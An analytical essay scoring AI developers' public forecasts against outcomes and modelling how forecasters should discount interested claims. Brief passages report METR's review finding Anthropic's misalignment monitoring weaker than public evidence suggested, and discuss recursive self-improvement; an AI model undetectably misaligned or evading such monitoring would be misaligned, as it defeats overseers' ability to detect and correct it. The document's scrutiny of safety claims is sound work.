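People can see within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, but Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years is much harder to check. If a 10 percent risk is spread evenly over the decade, any given year will pass without extinction 99 times in 100, so one such year is very weak evidence against his estimate. The public may not reason this way and could lose patience with the warning anyway. In a 2015 laboratory experiment on weather decisions, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that people trusted forecasts less after many false alarms, but made better decisions when the forecasts included a probability. This gives developers a practical reason to include probabilities in their warnings, as Hubinger did and Anthropic's prospectus did not.

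## How accurate developers' claims have been

The deadlines for many of the capability claims that developers made in 2025 have now passed. To score a claim fairly, we need the speaker's exact words, the date, a deadline, a test that someone else could apply, and the outcome. When a speaker gives a range, such as three to six months, we use the later end as the deadline. A forecast that comes true late counts as a miss, as it did for the genomics forecasts. A forecast that something "may" happen can't be wrong, so in the table below we score whether the event happened and note the hedge.

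### Which forecasts people remember

In Washington on 10 March 2025, Amodei predicted when AI would be writing 90 percent of the code, saying "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Critics have quoted the prediction ever since.

In the same conversation, Amodei made another forecast that is rarely quoted. He said Anthropic's models might reach the company's third safety level that year. A model at that level could help an unskilled person make a biological or chemical weapon. Two months later, Anthropic switched on its protections for that level because it could no longer rule out that its newest model had reached it.

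A collection of famous quotations will therefore be a biased sample. Suppose an executive makes 100 dated forecasts and half come true. If journalists revisit one miss in five but only one hit in twenty, they will cover ten misses and two or three hits, and only about a fifth of his forecasts will seem to have come true. Company announcements have the opposite bias. OpenAI published a long post when it met its goal of an AI research intern, and it would probably have written less if it had missed.

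Forecasts also change as people repeat them. In May 2025 Axios reported Amodei's view that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. In an interview that July, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), the host repeated the claim about jobs to him without the timeframe, which left a forecast that nobody could score.

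### Twelve claims

The claims in the table are mostly well known, so they share this bias. Altman made the claim about agents in his blog post *Reflections* (January 2025) and the one about novel insights in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). Elon Musk wrote on X, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's head of product, spoke on podcasts. The first six claims are about what AI can do, and the other six are about how much people use it or how it affects the economy.

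| Claim | Deadline | What had happened by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What AI can do** | | | |
| Musk, March 2024: AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | The best models still failed at much ordinary office work, though "smarter" has no agreed test | Missed |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: developers will probably have AI that works as a "midlevel engineer" in 2025 | End of 2025 | AI could do many programming tasks but needed close supervision | Partly met |
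| Weil, March 2025: AI will overtake people at competitive programming this year | End of 2025 | OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the top university contest; the best human team solved 11 | Met |
| Altman, June 2025: 2026 will likely bring systems that "can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | AI solved several famous open problems in mathematics | Met |
| Altman, October 2025: an intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | OpenAI announced it on 6 September | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
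| Anthropic, March 2025: AI that matches Nobel laureates in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | AI is outstanding at mathematics, but research agents still need frequent help | Open |
| **Use and economic effects** | | | |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90 percent of code in three to six months | September 2025 | It wrote roughly half at Anthropic and less elsewhere | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "may" write essentially all code in 12 months | March 2026 | In June 2026 Amodei claimed only "most" code, at major AI companies | Missed, but hedged |
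| Altman, January 2025: agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output in 2025 | End of 2025 | Agents were on sale, but few companies relied on them | Mostly missed, but hedged |
| Hassabis, January 2025: he hopes to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials this year | End of 2025 | His drug company, Isomorphic Labs, postponed its first trials to the end of 2026 | Missed |
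| Amodei, May 2025: one person will run a billion-dollar company in 2026 | End of 2026 | In June Amodei could point only to teams of a few people with hundreds of millions in revenue | Open |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | May 2030 | US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026 | Open |

Of the developers' claims that have come due, three of the five about capability came fully true, and none of the four about use did. The sample is small and hand-picked, and the result depends partly on how the claims are sorted. Two forecasts about code, counted here as claims about use, could instead count as capability claims, which would make the capability record three out of seven. OpenAI made all three of the claims that came true, at a time when it could already see how its unreleased models were doing.

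### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. His forecast was clearly wrong for the software industry as a whole, and when The Information had Anthropic's model, Claude, grade it at the six-month mark, Claude gave it an F. The generous reading is that he meant Anthropic's code.

Amodei later told Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked if he meant 90 percent of all its code, Amodei said that was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Seven months after the forecast, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimated that AI was writing nearer 50 percent of the lines that staff merged into Anthropic's shared code. The figure would be closer to 90 percent if it included single-use scripts. The estimate draws partly on private conversations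 with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it.

Kahn judged the forecast more favorably, as largely right for Anthropic, but did so a few months later, when AI's share of the code had probably risen. At Google DeepMind, AI was writing just over 75 percent of production code by the autumn of 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). One of the leading developers was therefore still below 90 percent a year after Amodei's deadline.

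Amodei was right about the direction of change but expected it too soon. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a ten-year forecast but far too wide for one of three to six months. Redwood Research is less concerned about the missed deadline than about Amodei's reluctance to admit it, because Anthropic's safety plans depend on people believing what the company says about its models.

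### The research intern and new mathematics

OpenAI set a date for its intern goal and had defined the goal by the time it said it had met it. It also published some of its measurements, which showed that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its human researchers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures the work people hand to agents, not the number of researchers that agents could replace. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, so this doesn't disprove its claim, but an intern that needs help on most tasks of that length is a modest achievement. OpenAI also used an AI agent to judge whether the tasks had succeeded.

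Altman's forecast about novel insights now looks too cautious. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the past six months, amid a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. In November three computer scientists published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas came from an OpenAI model. Outsiders can check a proof, so this claim has much better support than the one about the intern.

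### Jobs, agents and sales

Agents were slow to change work even at OpenAI, which sells them. Altman had said they might join the workforce in 2025, but at the start of 2026 a typical OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. Agents didn't work more total hours than the human researchers until June.

Employment data so far gives limited support to Amodei's forecast about office jobs. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they titled their paper *No Widespread Displacement*. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that American companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about one for every 800 people in the labour force.

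Amodei's forecast of job losses could still come true by 2030, but publishing it might also help prevent those losses. He writes that he warns about them so that governments and companies can prepare. If they had prepared, low unemployment would not be evidence against his forecast, but Congress has passed none of the wage insurance or retention incentives he proposes.

Developers' economic expectations have sometimes been too low. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Anthropic was aiming for annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion in 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Forecasts of mass unemployment, however, depend on customers reorganising their work around AI, and a company can sell a great deal of AI before that happens.

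### Sceptics and independent forecasters

Developers' errors matter less where other forecasters were further off, as they were about mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting political and economic events, how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average they gave it a 2.3 percent chance, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

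Sceptics more accurately predicted how people would use AI. On 1 January 2025, Gary Marcus predicted that companies would hype agents all year but the agents would stay unreliable outside narrow uses. His prediction was closer to what happened than Altman's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would spread through the economy slowly because organisations take years to change how they work. The unemployment figures fit this, though they also fit a fast change that has only just begun.

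Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. This has narrowly held so far. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The gap had been about 20 points in early 2025.

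In a blog post, Redwood Research measured how badly Amodei's forecast about code had missed. It took his words to imply about a 65 percent chance of reaching 90 percent within six months, and so a 35 percent chance of the miss that occurred. Someone who had put the chance of a miss at 70 percent would have given the real outcome twice as much probability, an advantage that forecasters call one *bit*. The post's author had expected a miss and claims an advantage of a little over one bit. That is a small difference on a single question, so this forecast alone is a poor reason to ignore Amodei.

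Independent forecasters' timelines moved closer to the developers' during 2026. In November the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all its authors expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Before that, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. Their forecast is now earlier than OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028, which OpenAI expects people to supervise. But their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up one developer's research, so the forecast is not fully independent of the companies.

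### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue text fairly convincingly. The company warned in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released only a version about a twelfth of the size and described this decision as an experiment. News outlets recast its caution in their headlines as a claim that the model was too dangerous to release.

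OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. That August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

No wave of fake news followed once anyone could download the full GPT-2 model, so it was not very dangerous. OpenAI's warning about language models in general came true a few years later, when cheap spam written by much better models became common. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 did the public little harm, though critics still bring it up.

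### Mythos

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 reminded many people of GPT-2, whose paper Amodei had co-written. Anthropic said the model was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, passed on the reaction that it "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't test the model. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the chance of exaggeration at 50/50.

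The UK government's AI Security Institute was able to test Claude Mythos Preview, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. By June there was enough public evidence for a broader review. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploiting weaknesses, into a single index.

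Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, or at tests that were too easy to separate them. Anthropic ran a few of the tests, but others came from outsiders. In one of the UK institute's simulations, Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, and no other model did so in any attempt.

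Epoch AI was less sure about the claims on finding flaws. In April, the number of serious flaws on record among 21 large organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level, and in May it was 262 percent above. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that several AI tools had already scanned, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos.

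Epoch AI confirmed half of Anthropic's claim and left the other half unresolved. The claim held up much better than OpenAI's claim about GPT-2, and the investors who sold cybersecurity shares in March had a real basis for selling. Nobody can say how much damage an unrestricted release would have done, because Anthropic never made one.

### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also makes reassuring claims about risk, which need checking too. In August 2026 it published a *Risk Report* (2026) covering its models up to mid-July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Part of its argument is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely".

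In the evaluation group METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

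This is weak support for the claim, because a safety argument that rests on limited capability stops holding as the models improve. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their effort as relatively lightweight, so they could have missed problems that Anthropic had missed or left out.

METR had far more access for a second review, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Three days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically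 accelerated progress. If METR is right, Anthropic had been slow to recognise how much its models could do. Crossing a threshold creates extra work for a company, which gives it a reason to place its models just below the threshold, although critics usually accuse developers of overstating what their models can do.

The same risk report discloses a gap in Anthropic's existing safeguards. In May 2025 the company began using filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that for the next 11 months these filters did not run on contractors' 133 million chats with the models. Anyone who trusted Anthropic's description of its safeguards during that time would have thought they covered more than they did.

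### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In autumn 2026, Google DeepMind gave two different answers about whether AI is speeding up its own development. Its October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states in one heading that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and in another that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. On 29 November, the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the company. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports his view that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had launched four of them in five weeks.

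Both statements could be true if AI speeds up only part of the research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. The coding then takes 7.5 days and the whole project takes 77.5, which is only about 1.3 times as fast even though AI does most of the coding. Google's figures suggest something like this. The News International reports that the share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, but about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

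The two accounts are harder to reconcile on what caused the improvement. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google attributed Argon's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment. Seven weeks later, Kavukcuoglu gave much of the credit for the Gemini 4 series to AI. The later models may really have had more help from AI than Argon did, but the audiences were also different. If the company admitted to rapid self-improvement in a safety report, it would face awkward questions about whether it should slow down. The same news in a financial newspaper helps explain why its parent, Alphabet, is spending about $205 billion on infrastructure this year.

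The October report is more reliable, because it came with measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave only an impression. The report can also help test his claim. Google DeepMind tracks its models' abilities on an internal index, which had been rising at a steady rate up to October. If AI has since become a major cause of progress, the index should now be rising faster, unless progress from other sources has slowed.

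## How a forecaster should discount the claims

Discounting a claim means giving it less weight as evidence, not believing the opposite. Suppose a forecaster gives a developer a 30 percent chance of reaching some goal on time. If the developer's chief executive would promise success however the work was going, his promise should leave her estimate at 30 percent, not lower it to 20. A claim should lower her estimate only if developers are more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true, as a company might when it is running out of money and needs a good story.

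### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk from a speaker with a stake in the outcome can still be informative, as long as the speaker and the listener don't want very different things.

In a version of their model for AI, a developer's progress toward a goal lies between 0 and 100, every value is equally likely, and only the developer knows the true one. The public wants to guess it correctly, but the developer wants the guess to be 10 points too high. If people took the developer's figures literally, it would add 10. Once they learned to subtract 10, it would add 20, and exact figures would soon mean nothing.

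Vague phrases can remain informative even when a developer wants people to overestimate its progress. Suppose people understand "early days" to mean below 30 and "well on the way" to mean above 30, so they guess the midpoints, 15 and 65. A developer at exactly 30 would like them to guess 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so it has no reason to prefer one phrase. A developer below 30 does better by saying "early days", and one above 30 does better by saying "well on the way", so each chooses the true phrase, though it gives only a rough idea of the developer's progress.

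The dividing line is at 50 minus twice the bias. If the developer wants people to guess 25 points too high, the line reaches zero, so the developer always says "well on the way" and nobody learns anything. The model assumes that listeners know how biased the speaker is and can never check the answer, which is too pessimistic for AI. But it gives a reason not to treat a biased speaker's precise figure as more informative than a vague one, unless somebody can check it.

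### Costly signals

Michael Spence explained in 1973 how people's actions can reveal qualities that their words can't. Employers can't see in advance which applicants will be productive, but they can infer it from a degree, even if the courses teach nothing useful, provided that productive people find it easier to earn one. How hard the action is matters less than how much harder it is for people faking the quality than for people who have it.

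Suppose a developer gains $2 billion from looking careful, and pausing a new model costs it $5 billion in sales. A developer that thinks the model is harmless would lose $3 billion by pausing, so it doesn't pause. A developer that fears an accident also expects the pause to prevent $4 billion in damage to itself, so it gains $1 billion by pausing. Outsiders can therefore tell the two apart by whether they pause. Now suppose a share sale is approaching and looking careful is worth $6 billion. Both developers gain by pausing, so outsiders can't tell from a pause whether a developer fears an accident.

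The same act can be good evidence one month and poor evidence another. Coxon's resignation was informative because somebody who didn't believe the warning would have had little reason to give up the job. Liability deters false statements of fact in a prospectus much more than it deters exaggerated warnings.

### How far one claim should move a forecast

The weight of evidence depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 30 of 100 developers with similar goals are on track. If each on-track developer announces good progress with probability 0.9, about 27 of the 30 will do so. If each off-track developer makes the same announcement with probability 0.6, about 42 of the other 70 will too. About 27 of the 69 announcements are then true, so hearing one should raise the forecast that a developer is on track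 from 30 to 39 percent.

Now suppose half of the 30 developers on track would take some costly action, but only a tenth of the other 70 would. That gives 15 true signals and 7 false ones, so the forecast for a developer that takes the action rises to 68 percent.

| What the forecaster learns | Probability if on track | Probability if not | Ratio | Forecast, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
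| The developer announces good progress | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| The developer says nothing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 10% |
| The developer does something costly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 68% |
| A second executive independently agrees with the announcement | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5, after 1.5 | 49% |
| A second executive with the same motive repeats it | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03, after 1.5 | 40% |

With these invented numbers, a developer's silence is much more informative than an announcement, because nearly every developer that can make the announcement does so. Forecasters should therefore notice when a developer stops mentioning a goal.

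The bottom row describes a common situation. The Information highlighted Jakub Pachocki's "very specific prediction" of when OpenAI would have an AI research intern and then more advanced AI researchers. Altman gave the same dates on the same livestream. Both were presenting one company plan, so a forecaster should count their statements as one prediction.

The 0.6 is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on what developers say when a project is going badly. Outsiders mostly learn that years later, from court cases and former employees. A forecaster can use the record of past claims instead. That record suggests using different ratios for different subjects, because developers have predicted what their models can do more accurately than how quickly people will use them.

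### Forecasts that change the outcome

The announcement may change the world as well as reveal something about it, and two papers from 1954 show how that affects a forecast. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a public prediction can be correct when people react to it. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts, which might draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. They all concluded that if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will be correct once people have reacted to it.

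Suppose a project's chance of success is 0.2 + 0.5*f*, where *f* is the developer's published forecast, because optimism attracts money and staff. The forecast is accurate only if *f* = 0.2 + 0.5*f*, which gives *f* = 0.4. If the developer announces 0.8, the chance becomes 0.6. The developer has exaggerated, but the chance would have been only 0.2 if nobody had expected the project to succeed.

A warning works in the other direction, because fear makes people take precautions. Suppose that announcing a forecast *f* makes the chance of a disaster 0.3 − 0.5*f*. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 0.2. Somebody who announces 0.4 lowers the chance to 0.1, so nine times out of ten no disaster happens and the warning looks wrong, although the chance would have been 0.3 without it. A forecaster who wanted only to be accurate would have announced 0.2, and the chance of disaster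 would have been 0.2 instead of 0.1.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning. A bank that predicts a customer will default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on the result. Perdomo and colleagues asked when such retraining settles on a stable forecast. In the project example, a forecaster who starts at 0.8 and always announces the last outcome will move to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, approaching 0.4. In the disaster example, she will go from 0.4 to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.175, alternating between too high and too low as she approaches 0.2. If people reacted more than twice as strongly, the swings would grow. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the forecast at which retraining settles is not always the best one to publish.

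Anyone whose warning doesn't come true can claim that it prevented the harm, so the argument is weak without an estimate of the slope, the 0.5 in these formulas. The slope depends on how much the forecast changes what people do and how much their actions change the outcome. For Hassabis's warning about hacking, security researchers could compare how many vulnerable servers hospitals and companies repaired in the weeks before and after his speech, then compare break-ins on repaired and unrepaired machines.

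A developer could compare the capability goals it announced with those it kept internal, looking at the staff and computing power each received and how often each was met. But developers presumably announce the goals they expect to meet, so this comparison would exaggerate the effect of announcing. It would help to study claims whose publicity varied by chance. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found in 2007 that the US government was less likely to send relief to foreign disasters that happened during the Olympic Games, when news programmes had less room for them. Researchers could similarly compare warnings about AI issued on busy and quiet news days.

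### Brokers and bridge builders

Investors have long had to use forecasts from interested sources. Stock analysts tend to favor companies whose share sales their own banks have handled. Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar (2007) studied how investors responded to analysts' recommendations, using the size of each trade to tell large investors from small ones. Small investors took the recommendations literally, buying after "buy" and "strong buy" and doing nothing after "hold". Large investors bought only after "strong buy", ignored "buy" and sold after "hold". They discounted recommendations even more when the analyst's bank had an interest in the company.

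The large investors moved the analysts' whole scale down a notch rather than ignoring the ratings or assuming the opposite. They treated "hold" as bad news because analysts so rarely wrote "sell". A forecaster can read developers in the same way. According to Ammon News, Altman introduced both dates with "we think it is plausible". From a chief executive whose company is raising money, "plausible" is a cautious word, perhaps the equivalent of "hold". By OpenAI's own measurements, he was right about the intern, so discounting that claim would have been a mistake.

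Bent Flyvbjerg's method for correcting promoters' estimates relies less on interpreting words. In 2002 he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl examined 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels and found that almost nine in ten had cost more than planned, with an average overrun of 45 percent for rail. Flyvbjerg therefore recommends starting from a *reference class*, a set of finished projects of the same kind, and asking where the new one is likely to fall among them. British transport guidance adopted the method in 2004, adding 40 percent to a railway's estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance.

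Flyvbjerg thinks some planners are honestly too optimistic and others distort their figures to win approval. The 40 percent correction covers both, so an official can use it without deciding which kind of planner she is dealing with. AI forecasters can likewise correct a developer's predicted dates using its record of past predictions, without knowing whether its chief executive is sincere.

For AI, however, the reference class has about a dozen well-known claims instead of 258 projects, and the answer can depend on which class the forecaster chooses. OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher could belong with earlier AI milestones, which developers often met, or with Collins's forecasts about medicine, which mostly failed. Promoters also have a reason to start with lower estimates once they know that the official will add 40 percent, just as the developer in Crawford and Sobel's model adds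 whatever the public subtracts.

### Who is surest

How much a forecaster should discount a claim also depends on who inside the company makes it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, MacKenzie described how confidence in the missiles' accuracy figures varied with people's distance from the work. The engineers who built and tested the guidance systems knew many ways the figures could be wrong. Officials and officers who were committed to the missiles but hadn't produced the figures were the most confident in them. People who opposed the programme or favoured rival weapons, such as bombers, were also doubtful. MacKenzie called this pattern a *certainty trough* because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

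If AI follows this pattern, researchers should hedge more than executives, investors and enthusiasts. A recent measurement fits it. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the evidence. AP (2026) gave no range in the summary line of its story, reporting only that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

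This pattern does not always hold. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who spent years among climate modellers, argued in 2005 that people who build a model can be too attached to it to see its faults, and that colleagues who work with observations are sometimes better judges. In AI, Coxon worked on pretraining and still sounded surer of disaster than most chief executives. But MacKenzie was describing doubt about whether a machine performs as its makers say, and people can be unsure of a figure but quite sure that they don't like where it is heading.

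### The AI Futures Project's November update

METR's estimate changed at least one prominent forecast within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to 2027, and named METR's report as the biggest reason. They combined several methods, which rely on companies' own claims to very different degrees.

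| Method | What it depends on | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in *research taste*, skill at choosing experiments | The measured pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much AI speeds up researchers' work | Reports from the researchers themselves | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | A graph from Anthropic | Late 2027 |
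| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on a capability index | The index, plus staff reports or an assumption about last year | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | The assumption that better software alone can keep accelerating progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | METR's estimate | February 2027 |

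Self-reports deserve some suspicion. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. The tools are much better now, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) concluded that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

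The method that relies most directly on self-reports gives the latest date in the table, so Lifland and colleagues' forecast of 2027 doesn't come from believing the staff. Distrusting the staff can also bring the date forward. In the method based on the capability index, accepting the staff's figures gives December 2027, while assuming that AI provided no meaningful help a year ago gives July 2027, because all the speed-up must then have happened in 12 months. If staff always exaggerate by the same factor, their reports overstate AI's contribution but still show its proportional growth correctly. For example, if the true contribution rises from 10 to 40 percent and staff always report double, they will report a rise from 20 to 80 percent, which is also a fourfold increase.

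The forecast therefore depends mostly on METR's estimate, which is somewhere between an independent measurement and a company statement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. It used Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks, and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

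Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Taking 80 percent of the extra 0.9, which is 0.72, and adding it to the normal pace of 1 roughly reproduces their figure. The same calculation with the figure for all developers gives only about 1.3. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would inflate the apparent acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The forecast depends heavily on which explanation is right, and also on the 80 percent, which is a judgment.

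Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November. When a measurement contradicts a model, either could be wrong. If METR were five times as likely to report such a figure when it was true as when it was false, a forecaster who fully trusted the model should have raised the probability from 4 percent to about 17 percent. Lifland and colleagues moved much further, which makes sense only if they already had serious doubts about the model. They looked for its faults but reached no strong conclusion. They also did not fully accept METR's figure, since the version of the model that takes it as given predicts February 2027, earlier than their other methods suggest.

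The change was also abrupt. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario in February and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, which they revised to 75 percent in July. If METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is now five months ahead of the same scenario. Progress can be behind on most measures and ahead on this one, but a forecast that changes this much because of one report could change back because of another. Lifland and Kokotajlo do deserve credit for publishing scores of their own predictions, which few forecasters do.

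### What only the company knows

Most people who used METR's estimate couldn't inspect the evidence behind it. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and it reported that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a good reason. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's word.

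Mowshowitz (2026) thinks outsiders had been discounting the claims too heavily. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), he argues that people with inside information had long been saying it was alarming, so nobody should have been astonished when METR saw the information and agreed. METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

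Scores for released models are consistent with a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change of pace. The acceleration shows up clearly only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and nobody outside the company can test those. Outside testing of released models is also getting harder, according to the full title of a METR post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A forecaster who refuses to use anything developers say will increasingly rely on old information.

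But Mowshowitz is judging the insiders by a warning that turned out to be right. Amodei also had inside information when he said AI would write 90 percent of code within six months. Insiders know more about their models than about their customers, and they choose what to disclose.

Developers also do not always exaggerate in the direction that critics expect. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, the threshold in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR reviewed the private version and calculated that one set of figures in it implied an acceleration of 1.97. A forecaster who assumed Anthropic was boasting and lowered its public figure would have moved further from the truth as METR sees it.

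On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its amended prospectus as saying that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic had several incentives that could have affected this announcement. Meeting the threshold creates work for its staff, admitting it late could expose the company to lawsuits, and faster progress was exciting news nine days before its shares began trading. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom, which is odd for a company that wants attention, although prospective shareholders were likely to hear the news anyway. Since Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its decision, the announcement is better evidence of what its managers expect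 than of what will happen.

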